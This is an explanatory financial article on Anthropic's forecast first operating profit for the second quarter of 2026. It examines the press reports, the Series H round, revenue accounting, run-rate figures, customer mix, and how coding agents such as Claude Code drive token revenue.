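# Anthropic's first profitable quarter: the $10.9 billion forecast for Q2 2026 and its outcome

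## What Anthropic told investors in May 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It develops the Claude family of models, which answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer, and sells access to them largely to businesses and software developers. Seven people founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned public share sale, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

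Models of this kind cost a great deal before any customer pays for them. A developer needs chips and data-centre capacity, together called compute, to train a model, and then more compute to run it for customers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it has "incurred net losses in each year since our founding" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*). In the summer of 2025, it told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028.

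### The Wall Street Journal's report

On May 20, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected its first operating profit, $559 million for April to June. The company forecast revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter, up from $4.8 billion in January to March. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* (2026), a summary of the Journal's article, the profit figure accounted for the cost of training models but not stock-based pay, and Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, down from 71 cents in the first quarter.

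The Journal reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was growing faster than Zoom's had during the pandemic, and faster than Google's and Facebook's had before they went public. CNBC's *Anthropic set to hit $10.9 billion in revenue during second quarter* added that one quarter at that level would exceed the company's sales for all of 2025.

The article also warned that Anthropic intended to increase its spending on compute and so "might not remain profitable for the full year". Zitron (2026) quotes this wording in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, a hostile commentary published the next day. Other outlets varied in how strongly they stated the warning. Engadget's *Anthropic is reportedly about to have its first profitable quarter* went further, reporting that Anthropic did not expect a profit in the following quarters.

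The Journal's sentence does not make clear what "full year" covers. A company can lose money in the autumn and still make a profit for the year if its earlier profits were large enough, or make money in every remaining quarter and still post a loss for the year because of a bad start. The published accounts do not show which of these Anthropic had in mind. The safest reading is that it forecast one profitable quarter and gave no assurance of a second.

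### Where the figures came from

Anthropic gave the forecast to investors from whom it was raising money but did not publish it. The Journal reported the figures. Rijo points out that none of the accounts quotes an Anthropic executive or spokesperson on the numbers.

Reuters and CNBC confirmed the figures the same day through anonymous sources. The Reuters report, *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* (Dastin and Soni, 2026), cited a person familiar with the matter, who gave the same revenue and profit and said they came from recent fundraising materials. CNBC's source confirmed the revenue for both quarters and said Anthropic would post its first profitable quarter if it hit the target. Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue* (2026) lists Bloomberg as another outlet that independently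 confirmed the figures.

This is good evidence that Anthropic gave investors these numbers, but much weaker evidence that the numbers were right, since the sources were probably all describing the same documents. No auditor had checked the forecast, and none could yet have verified the result, because 41 of the quarter's 91 days remained. Even the figure for the finished first quarter was hard to assess because, as the Journal noted in a passage that Zitron also reproduced, nobody outside Anthropic knew what accounting methods it had used for revenue and costs. A private company does not have to follow the reporting rules for public ones. By August, Anthropic was giving prospective investors a first-quarter figure of $4.73 billion instead of $4.8 billion, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported.

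Zitron found it suspicious that the forecast was so exact when the quarter was barely half over, and that it leaked during a funding round. The second point has some merit, because a company raising money wants to look good. The first can be roughly checked for revenue. Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue since the start of 2026 had already reached $10 billion. If that count ran to about May 20, subtracting $4.8 billion for the first quarter leaves $5.2 billion for the first 50 days of the second, or about $104 million a day. Anthropic then needed another $5.7 billion in the remaining 41 days, or about $139 million a day, to reach $10.9 billion.

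To meet the forecast, daily revenue had to average about a third more in the rest of the quarter than it had so far. The daily average had already almost doubled, from about $53 million in the first quarter to $104 million, so the forecast could come true even if growth slowed. This calculation is rough because it uses a round number from the press and an assumed date, but it does make the revenue forecast look conservative.

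Dastin and Soni of Reuters wrote that sales could reach "at least" $10.9 billion, which sounds like a floor, whereas most other outlets treated the number as the expected result. That wording would fit a cautious forecast, and a company that hopes to list its shares within months has a reason to choose a target it can beat. On costs, outsiders had no comparable way to test the $559 million from the published figures.

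### The funding round

The investors who saw the forecast were deciding whether to join Anthropic's Series H, its latest private share sale. Two days after the Journal's article, *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* (Curry, 2026) put the expected size of the round at $30 billion and the valuation at $900 billion, above the $852 billion valuation of its rival OpenAI. Investors reportedly had 48 hours to say how much they wanted, according to Analytics Drift.

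The round turned out to be more than twice as large. On May 28 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. A post-money valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the business at $900 billion before the round, the figure the press had already reported. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026), Anthropic's valuation had been $61.5 billion in March 2025, so it had risen almost sixteenfold in a little over a year.

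At a valuation of $965 billion, the forecast profit of $559 million hardly mattered as income. Four quarters at that level would total about $2.2 billion, and the valuation was more than 430 times that. It was about 22 times four quarters of the forecast revenue. The profit mattered to investors as a first sign that revenue could grow faster than the cost of earning it.

On June 1, four days after announcing the round, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Rijo reported that the public versions of October 26 and November 2 showed second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, results that replaced the forecast.

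### From revenue to net result

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages. Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a period under accounting rules, so the $65 billion from investors does not count. Subtracting the costs of running the business gives the operating profit. For an AI developer, the largest of these costs is compute, and the rest include salaries, marketing and administration. Accounting for interest, other financing items and tax then gives the net profit or net loss.

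The May forecast fills in the upper part of such a statement:

| Line | What it covers | Forecast, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales to customers | $10.9 billion |
| Compute | Chips and data-centre capacity, for training models and for running them | about $6.1 billion |
| Other operating costs | Salaries, marketing, administration and the like, without pay in shares | about $4.2 billion |
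| Operating profit | Revenue minus the two lines of costs | $559 million |
| Financing items and tax | Interest, changes in the value of certain debts, tax | not reported |
| Net result | What is left at the end | not reported |

Only the revenue and operating profit are Anthropic's own dollar figures. The compute line is $10.9 billion multiplied by the forecast share of 56 cents per dollar, and the line below it is the remainder after subtracting compute and the $559 million operating profit from revenue.

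The forecast of $10.9 billion was about 127 percent above the first quarter's revenue of $4.8 billion. PYMNTS and The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* both gave the rise as 130 percent. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, since a rise from $4.75 billion to $10.95 billion would be slightly more than 130 percent. The later first-quarter figure of $4.73 billion would also give slightly more than 130 percent. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to the documents that Fortune described, so the forecast implied that revenue would be nearly fourteen times as high as a year earlier.

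Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, an operating margin of about 5 percent. With a margin that thin, small forecasting errors could have a large effect on profit. The forecast implies total operating costs of about $10.3 billion. If those costs had been 5.4 percent higher, or compute costs alone about 9 percent higher, there would have been no operating profit. Revenue 5 percent above the forecast, with costs unchanged, would have roughly doubled it.

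At Anthropic, the lower part of the income statement outweighed the upper part. The company had raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are debts that the holder can exchange for shares. If a note converts into 1,000 shares and the share price rises from $100 to $300, the note's value rises from $100,000 to $300,000. A company that carries the note at its current value has to book the extra $200,000 as a loss, though it has paid no cash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion from the prospectus, nearly five times the revenue for the same half-year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed that loss to the rising value of Anthropic's stock, which forced the company to revalue its notes.

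The Journal used the phrase "First Profitable Quarter" in its headline without specifying the type of profit. The $559 million was an operating profit, and none of the May reports included a forecast for net income.

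## How use of Claude becomes quarterly revenue

Anthropic's $10.9 billion revenue forecast was the sum of a very large number of small charges. Customers pay for Claude by usage or by the month, and they buy it from Anthropic or through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. How a customer pays affects when Anthropic can count the money as revenue, and where the customer buys can affect how much of it counts.

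### Metered use and subscriptions

Most of the revenue comes from metered use. A business connects its own software to Claude, and Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper models, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A job in which the model reads 300,000 tokens and writes 40,000 therefore costs the customer one dollar, which Anthropic earns when the model does the work. This revenue can rise without new users, because one programmer who gives a long task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can trigger many calls to the model.

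Subscriptions bring in money more evenly. An individual pays $20 a month for the Pro plan, or $100 or $200 for a Max plan with higher limits. A standard seat on the Team plan costs $20 a month if the employer pays for a year at once. If a firm pays $240 on June 1 for a year's seat, Anthropic counts only $20 of it as revenue in the second quarter and the other $220 over the following 11 months. Large companies often pay both ways, since the Enterprise plan charges a fee per seat plus usage at the ordinary token rates.

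Metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21 percent, according to Sacra's account of the filed figures. For 2025, 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese summary of the confidential draft prospectus, gives about $3.8 billion from metered use and $789 million from subscriptions, which puts the subscription share at 17 percent. Anthropic still expected metered use to supply the great bulk of its revenue for the foreseeable future. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, went further in an interview with Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money*, predicting that subscriptions would disappear, though the filed figures so far show their share growing.

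### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The 79 and 21 percent shares are divided by how customers pay, so they already include sales through cloud providers. A bank that rents its computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same account without having to approve a new supplier. Amazon collects the money, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

Sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent, about $2.16 billion, in 2025. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relayed these figures from the confidential draft, which Reuters obtained in September 2026. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees on the 2025 sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, 60 percent of it through these outside channels, so a dispute or delay there could hold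 up money that Anthropic had already counted as revenue.

Accountants have two ways to record such a sale. Gross booking counts everything the customer paid as revenue and treats the cloud company's fee as a cost. Net booking counts only what remains after the fee. For $100 of Claude sold at the 2025 average fee, the two methods give:

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
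| Fee recorded as a cost | $16 | none |
| Left to cover all other costs | $84 | $84 |

Anthropic books these sales gross. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, confirmed this from the public prospectus of October 26, and Anthropic had already explained its reasoning in the confidential draft. Under accounting rules, a company reports a sale gross if it is the principal, meaning that it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, rather than an agent. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and provides the service. It records the cloud companies' fees under sales, marketing and partnerships. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, writes that the three cloud companies "resell" Claude. They do in the everyday sense, but a reseller in the strict sense would be the principal, and Anthropic's accounts treat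 them as agents.

The choice between gross and net booking doesn't affect the $559 million of forecast profit, because the fee is deducted either way, but it changes every ratio that divides by revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that net booking would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. The 2025 fees were within that range, at 7.7 percent of the year's revenue. A reduction of 6 to 10 percent would lower the $10.9 billion revenue forecast to between $9.8 billion and $10.2 billion, and raise the expected compute cost per dollar of revenue from 56 cents to between 60 and 62 cents.

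### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI records some of its sales through partners such as Microsoft net, after subtracting the partner's share. In June 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice. Based on the fees Anthropic paid, OpenAI's claim is too high for 2025, when the whole difference was $351 million. But by May 2026 Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly pace of $47 billion. Fees of 7.7 percent on that amount would be $3.6 billion, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim.

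Both companies may be following the rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the regulator. Axios compared Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in the summer with OpenAI's $40 billion and found that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead under net booking.

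That calculation adjusts only Anthropic's revenue. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, explains that when a customer spends a dollar on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its own share of about 20 cents. On the same $100 sale, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI about $20. Subtracting the fee lowers Anthropic's figure to $84, which is still more than four times OpenAI's. Reporting both companies' sales on a gross basis would multiply this part of OpenAI's revenue by about five. How much that would close the gap depends on how much OpenAI sells through cloud partners. The 6 to 10 percent is therefore a good estimate of what Anthropic's method adds to its own revenue, but not of how much the two methods distort the comparison.

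### Run-rate revenue

Until it filed the prospectus, Anthropic mostly described its growth with run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent short period to a full year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got from a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. As an invented but plausible example, metered sales of $2.8 billion in 28 days and subscriptions of $900 million a month would give $36.4 billion plus $10.8 billion, a run-rate of $47.2 billion, though the company would have taken in less than $4 billion that month.

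Patience collected most of the figures that Anthropic disclosed up to May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* adds a figure for July 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* adds one for July 2026. Dividing each figure by 12 gives approximate monthly sales.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Per month |
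|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | $7 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | $83 million |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | $333 million |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $750 million |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $1.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $3.9 billion |
| End of July 2026 | above $65 billion | $5.4 billion |

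These figures are enough to reconstruct the second-quarter forecast. The quarter's 91 days are exactly one fourth of the 364 days in 13 periods of 28 days, so its revenue should be about one fourth of its average run-rate. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic's April 6 announcement that the run-rate had passed $30 billion. If the run-rate reached $47 billion on May 28, when Anthropic announced its funding round, it rose by $17 billion in 52 days, or about $2.3 billion a week.

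A straight line through those two points rises from $28.4 billion on April 1 to about $58 billion on June 30. The average is $43.2 billion, and a fourth of that is $10.8 billion, just under the $10.9 billion forecast. If growth had stopped on May 28, the quarter would still have brought in about $10.3 billion. Both results would be higher if the $47 billion figure dates from earlier in May.

We can test the method on the first quarter, whose revenue is known. Straight lines between the run-rates for the end of 2025, February, March and early April give only about $4 billion, while Anthropic reported $4.73 billion. The method probably underestimates revenue because a run-rate based on the past 28 days reflects sales from about two weeks earlier, on average, and Anthropic's sales were growing fast. In the second quarter, two weeks of growth added about $4.6 billion to the run-rate, equivalent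 to as much as $1.1 billion of revenue over the quarter. Correcting for this would bring the straight-line estimate for the second quarter close to $12 billion.

The forecast therefore left room for a setback, and one came in June. A temporary Commerce Department ban on Anthropic's leading models helped slow revenue growth that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Touts 14-Fold Jump in Revenue for Would-Be Investors*, but revenue for the quarter beat the forecast. Anthropic was similarly cautious about its run-rate. The Next Web reported that the company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July, and the figure passed $65 billion.

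### Why some reports gave $10 billion for 2025

Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion. Your AI Reference (2026), a news site, reported $10 billion "in annual revenue", more than twice the filed amount. Most likely, someone rounded up the run-rate from the turn of the year, about $9 billion, and mistook it for the year's sales.

Both numbers can be right because Anthropic earned so much of the year's revenue in its last three months. Sacra gives $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. Four quarters at that level would total $8.2 billion, not far below the reported run-rate, but first-quarter revenue was only about $376 million. Gross booking does not contribute to the gap, since the $4.585 billion already includes the cloud companies' fees.

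Tech Jack Solutions made the same mistake in June 2026, when it compared the $47 billion run-rate with the $10.9 billion forecast and attributed the $36 billion difference to the cloud companies' share of sales. The run-rate is an annual figure, and four quarters at the forecast $10.9 billion would come to $43.6 billion, so most of the difference disappears. Sacra distinguishes the two measures in its text, but the top of its profile gives 2026 revenue as $80 billion, which is its estimate of the run-rate at the end of October. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion.

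### Who the customers are

Anthropic has tens of millions of customers, but a few thousand companies supply most of its revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the filed counts for the twelve months to September 30, 2026:

| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | more than 11,900 |
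| Above $1 million | more than 1,900 |
| Above $10 million | about 250 |

Each row includes the customers in the rows below it. The 11,900 customers in the top row generated $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue for those twelve months, an average of about $2.2 million each. Sacra estimates that there are roughly 40 million smaller customers. They generated the other 26 percent, an average of about $230 each, which is slightly less than the price of a year of the Pro plan.

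SiliconANGLE (2026) reported more than 500 customers spending above $1 million in February 2026, up from a few dozen two years earlier, and Patience reported more than 1,000 by early April. These counts are not quite comparable with the filed 1,900, because Patience's figure is based on annualized spending. A company that began spending $200,000 a month in July would count as a $2.4 million customer on an annualized basis, but it would have spent only $600,000 by September 30, too little to join the filed $1 million group. The increase since April was therefore probably larger than the counts suggest.

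Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8.3 billion. None of them supplied more than 10 percent, whereas two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent in 2025. Sacra also reports that customers outside the top five generated 79 percent of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21 percent for the five. If the same five companies led throughout, they supplied about 29 percent of revenue in the first half, which includes the forecast quarter.

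The 10 percent ceiling is consistent with Amazon's and Google's large role as sales channels. Because Anthropic is the principal in these sales, a bank that uses Claude is Anthropic's customer, even when Amazon sends the bill.

Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts that freedom with Anthropic's fixed commitments to its suppliers. On September 30 the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it had taken in during the previous three months. Rolfes called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual" in his interview with Lauricella. Anthropic may also have to turn away some revenue. According to Sacra, the company estimated that customers who broke its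 usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

So far, customers as a group have increased their spending. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of approximately 900 percent as of September 30. This measure is usually defined as what a company's customers from a year earlier pay now, divided by what they paid then. It includes the effect of cancellations and reduced spending but excludes new customers. At 900 percent, a group that paid $1 million a year ago pays $9 million today.

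Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If Anthropic's 900 percent retention figure compares those two quarters across all customers, revenue from existing customers grew to nine times its earlier level and made up nearly three quarters of the total. Companies choose the period and the customers for this calculation differently, so that share is only an estimate. Retention can also reach 900 percent when many customers leave. If ten customers each paid $1 million last year, and five left while the other five raised their spending to $18 million each, retention would be 900 percent.

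## Coding tools and agents as the source of growth

When the forecast leaked in May 2026, most commentators explaining it first cited demand from programmers. Analytics Drift (2026) called enterprise adoption of Claude Code the "growth engine", and The Next Web credited a surge in corporate demand for Claude's coding abilities. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, began his comments on the company's growth by observing that "agentic coding really works". The explanation is plausible because a coding agent uses far more tokens than a chat does, but it is much harder to show how much of the quarter's revenue came from coding.

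### How an agent works through a task

Claude Code is a program that passes messages between a programmer's files and the model. The model can't open a file itself. It only reads and writes text, so when it needs a file it writes a request in a set format, and Claude Code opens the file and sends back the contents. Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice, and a programmer asks Claude Code to fix it. The work might go like this:

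1. Claude Code sends the model the request, along with its standing instructions and a description of each action the model can ask for.
2. The model asks for a search of the code for the word "tax". Claude Code runs the search and sends back the matches.
3. The model asks to read the three most promising files, then writes a short plan.
4. The model writes a replacement for the faulty lines, and Claude Code changes the file.
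5. The model asks for the shop's automatic tests. One fails because the refund page relied on the old behaviour, and the error message goes back to the model.
6. The model corrects the refund page and asks for the tests again. They pass, and the model describes its changes for the programmer to review.

Each step takes at least one call to the model, and some take many. The model stores nothing between calls, so Claude Code has to send the whole exchange again each time, including the instructions, search results, files, edits and error message. The input therefore grows with every call. A long chat grows in the same way, but a person usually adds only a few sentences at a time, while a failed test can add thousands of tokens.

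In spring 2026, Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, a hypothetical chat question of 1,000 tokens, including the standing instructions, with a 500-token answer would cost 1.75 cents. This figure doesn't account for the model's new tokenizer, which splits the same text into more tokens.

The agent's task starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and takes 30 calls. On each call the model writes 500 tokens and the result of its action adds 1,500, all of which the next call reads along with everything before it. The first call reads 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the last 78,000. The calls read 1.47 million tokens in total, so the model reads each token about 19 times on average.

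Caching makes this repetition cheaper. Anthropic stores the processed form of a text's beginning for a few minutes and reuses it if the next call starts the same way. An agent mostly adds to the end of the exchange, so nearly all the earlier text can be reused. Storing new text cost $6.25 per million tokens, a quarter more than the ordinary input price, but reading it again from the cache cost $0.50.

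| | Chat answer | Agent task without caching | Agent task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Tokens read at the ordinary price | 1,000 | 1,470,000 | none |
| New tokens read and stored | none | none | 78,000 |
| Tokens read from the cache | none | none | 1,392,000 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Cost | $0.0175 | $7.73 | $1.56 |

The agent's task costs as much as 89 chat answers with caching, and about 440 without it. Longer tasks cost disproportionately more. If a task starts with S tokens and grows by g tokens per call, n calls read nS + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens. Doubling the example's length to 60 calls more than triples the tokens read, to 4.74 million, and raises the cost with caching to $3.91. Agents can limit this growth by replacing older parts of the exchange with a summary.

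Willison reported the token counts for a much larger job in July 2026, a project on the programming toolkit Bun that used many agents in parallel. The agents read 72 billion tokens from the cache and 5.9 billion from outside it, and wrote 690 million. About 92 percent of the tokens they read came from the cache, close to the 95 percent in the invented example.

That project's estimated bill was $165,000, which matches the rates Sacra lists for Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, if cached reading cost a tenth of the ordinary price. Without caching, the same work would have cost about $814,000, so caching cut the bill to about a fifth, as in the example.

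### Claude Code's growth since 2025

Claude Code began as a research preview in February 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*) and became generally available in May. In *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, Asplund (2025) estimated for Sacra that Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $400 million by July, 23 times as much as three months earlier. That was 8 percent of Anthropic's total.

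Anthropic (2025) first reported Claude Code's run-rate revenue in a September funding announcement, putting it above $500 million. In December, when it announced it was buying Bun, Anthropic (2025) said Claude Code had reached $1 billion in November. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported more than $2.5 billion. In *Anthropic acquires Bun*, Willison (2025) collected company-wide totals for 2025, which can be used to estimate Claude Code's share.

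| Date | Claude Code's run-rate | Anthropic's total run-rate | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over $500 million | over $5 billion | about 10% |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | between $7 billion and $9 billion | 11 to 14% |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

The November total is between the published figures for October and year-end. Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue rose each time, but in February more than 80% still came from other products.

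The February announcement also shows that the jump came mostly in early 2026. Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the beginning of the year, so it can't have been much above $1.25 billion at New Year. It grew by a quarter at most in the last weeks of 2025, then doubled in six weeks. The number of weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, which means most of the increase came from new users rather than heavier use by existing ones. Business subscriptions to Claude Code quadrupled over the same period, and enterprise customers came to supply more than half of Claude Code's revenue.

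Anthropic (2026) updated its total run-rate on April 6 but gave no figure for Claude Code, leaving the product's run-rate at the start of the forecast quarter unreported.

### The evidence from large customers

Analytics Drift supported its claim about Claude Code with the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year, which rose from about 500 to more than 1,000 between February and April. Anthropic announced that increase but did not attribute it to coding. The company's total run-rate also more than doubled in those eight weeks. If every customer's spending doubles, all those who were spending between $500,000 and $1 million pass $1 million, whatever they use Claude for. The count shows that large companies were spending more, but it is little evidence of why. Almost all of the increase also came before the second quarter began.

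The prospectus contains more direct evidence about coding. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5 percent of those with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026) reports both figures in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, and Rijo confirms the $75 figure.

This compares the average of one group with the top of another, so it doesn't show what a typical Claude Code user spends, which could be far less. GeekPark drops the 5 percent in its own summary and so reports that Claude Code users in general spend 20 times as much as their colleagues. The comparison also covers only Enterprise plan users, and only the quarter after the forecast.

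Even so, at a ratio of twenty to one, five of the heaviest programmers bring in as much revenue as 100 colleagues who don't use Claude Code. Twenty times an average below $75 is less than $1,500 a month, which is believable for one busy programmer. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that his own use of Claude Code over 30 days would have cost $1,199.79 at token prices, and he described himself as a moderately heavy user.

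Uber's technology chief reported that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. Willison did not find that alarming, since a company setting its budget in 2025 could hardly have anticipated how good the tool would become that November. But Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending was harder to justify because he could not yet connect it to more useful features for customers.

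Some of the demand may have been accidental. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had mistakenly spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The account is second-hand, the company is unnamed, and the amount is hard to believe. If the account is true, the accidental spending was equal to more than 4 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

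### How much of the second quarter came from coding

Anthropic's accounts do not break down revenue by product. The split between metered use and subscriptions does not show how much revenue comes from coding, because Claude Code earns revenue from both.

By a rough estimate, Claude Code supplied $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion of the $11.555 billion in revenue that Anthropic later reported for the second quarter. The lower figure assumes that Claude Code kept the share of the run-rate it had in February, about 18 percent. But that share was rising, because Claude Code had supplied about a quarter of the company's growth since New Year. The higher figure assumes that it also supplied a quarter of the growth from February to the $47 billion run-rate that Anthropic announced in May, which would put Claude Code's own run-rate at about $10.8 billion, or 23 percent of the total.

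Besides selling Claude Code, Anthropic charges the makers of Cursor, a code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for access to its models. Willison cites an August 2025 VentureBeat report that these two products accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's run-rate, which was then $4 billion. Together with Claude Code, they made up nearly 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2025.

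The two outside products must have supplied a smaller share by 2026, since no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of that year. Cursor had also begun to build its own models. If the 10 percent limit also held within the second quarter, the two companies supplied at most $2.3 billion of that quarter's revenue. Adding the higher estimate for Claude Code gives $5 billion, or 43 percent of the quarter's revenue.

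Between 18 and 43 percent of second-quarter revenue can therefore be traced to coding, though the upper end depends on generous assumptions. The true share is probably above 18 percent, since many other companies build coding tools on Claude or use it directly in their own software work. According to AllMind, a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put the company's share of enterprise spending on AI coding at 54 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. Coding may well have brought in more than half of the quarter's revenue, but these figures don't prove it.

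#### The same work at a higher price

A change in pricing also contributed to the growth in coding revenue. In August 2025, an Enterprise seat included enough usage for a typical workday. Anthropic later changed the plan to $20 a month plus token charges. Willison dates the change to November 2025, based on a company spokesperson's statement to The Information, and notes that the new terms applied to existing customers only when they renewed.

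Willison's own use shows how much that could matter. He pays $100 a month for a Max plan and got about $1,200 worth of tokens from Claude Code. If an employer had paid $100 for a seat that included the same use and then renewed on the new terms, its bill for that employee would have risen about twelvefold for the same work. Few employees use that much, and nobody has published how many contracts came up for renewal between April and June. Still, some of the quarter's growth probably came from charging customers more for work they were already doing.

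#### Cowork and other office work

Claude Cowork does for office work what Claude Code does for programming. It reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026 and told prospective shareholders that its adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", as Rijo reports.

Cowork was about five months old at the end of June, and Claude Code was still small at that age. Asplund estimated Claude Code's annualized revenue at $400 million in July 2025, when it was about five months old. That rate would bring in $100 million over a quarter, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Even at five times that rate, Cowork would have supplied less than 5 percent. The comparison in the prospectus may also refer to users rather than revenue.

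Ordinary office use reaches many employees but brings in little revenue from each. Analytics Drift reported in May that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb was giving 30,000 employees access to Claude. The average in the prospectus implies at most $75 a month per person for people without Claude Code. At that rate, the 30,000 employees would bring in $2.25 million a month, the same as about 1,500 of the heaviest programmers.

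Businesses also use metered access to build Claude into customer service, document review and other software. That revenue could be large, but the published accounts do not separate it from coding revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic has not reported significant revenue from scientific research, another market it is pursuing.

Anthropic's coding tools probably helped its office products too. *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, by the research firm Sacra, argues that Anthropic used its own coding model to build and release other products faster. The company launched more than thirty products and features in January 2026, including Cowork. If Sacra is right, some of the revenue from office work is an indirect result of the coding tools.

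#### New models

Better models may also explain the growth, but this explanation overlaps with coding, because programmers used the models through Claude Code and had more reason to use it as the models improved. Claude Code had been on sale for months when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Willison considers that release, together with improvements to the tools around it, the point when coding agents became reliable enough for everyday work. Claude Code's revenue doubled in early 2026.

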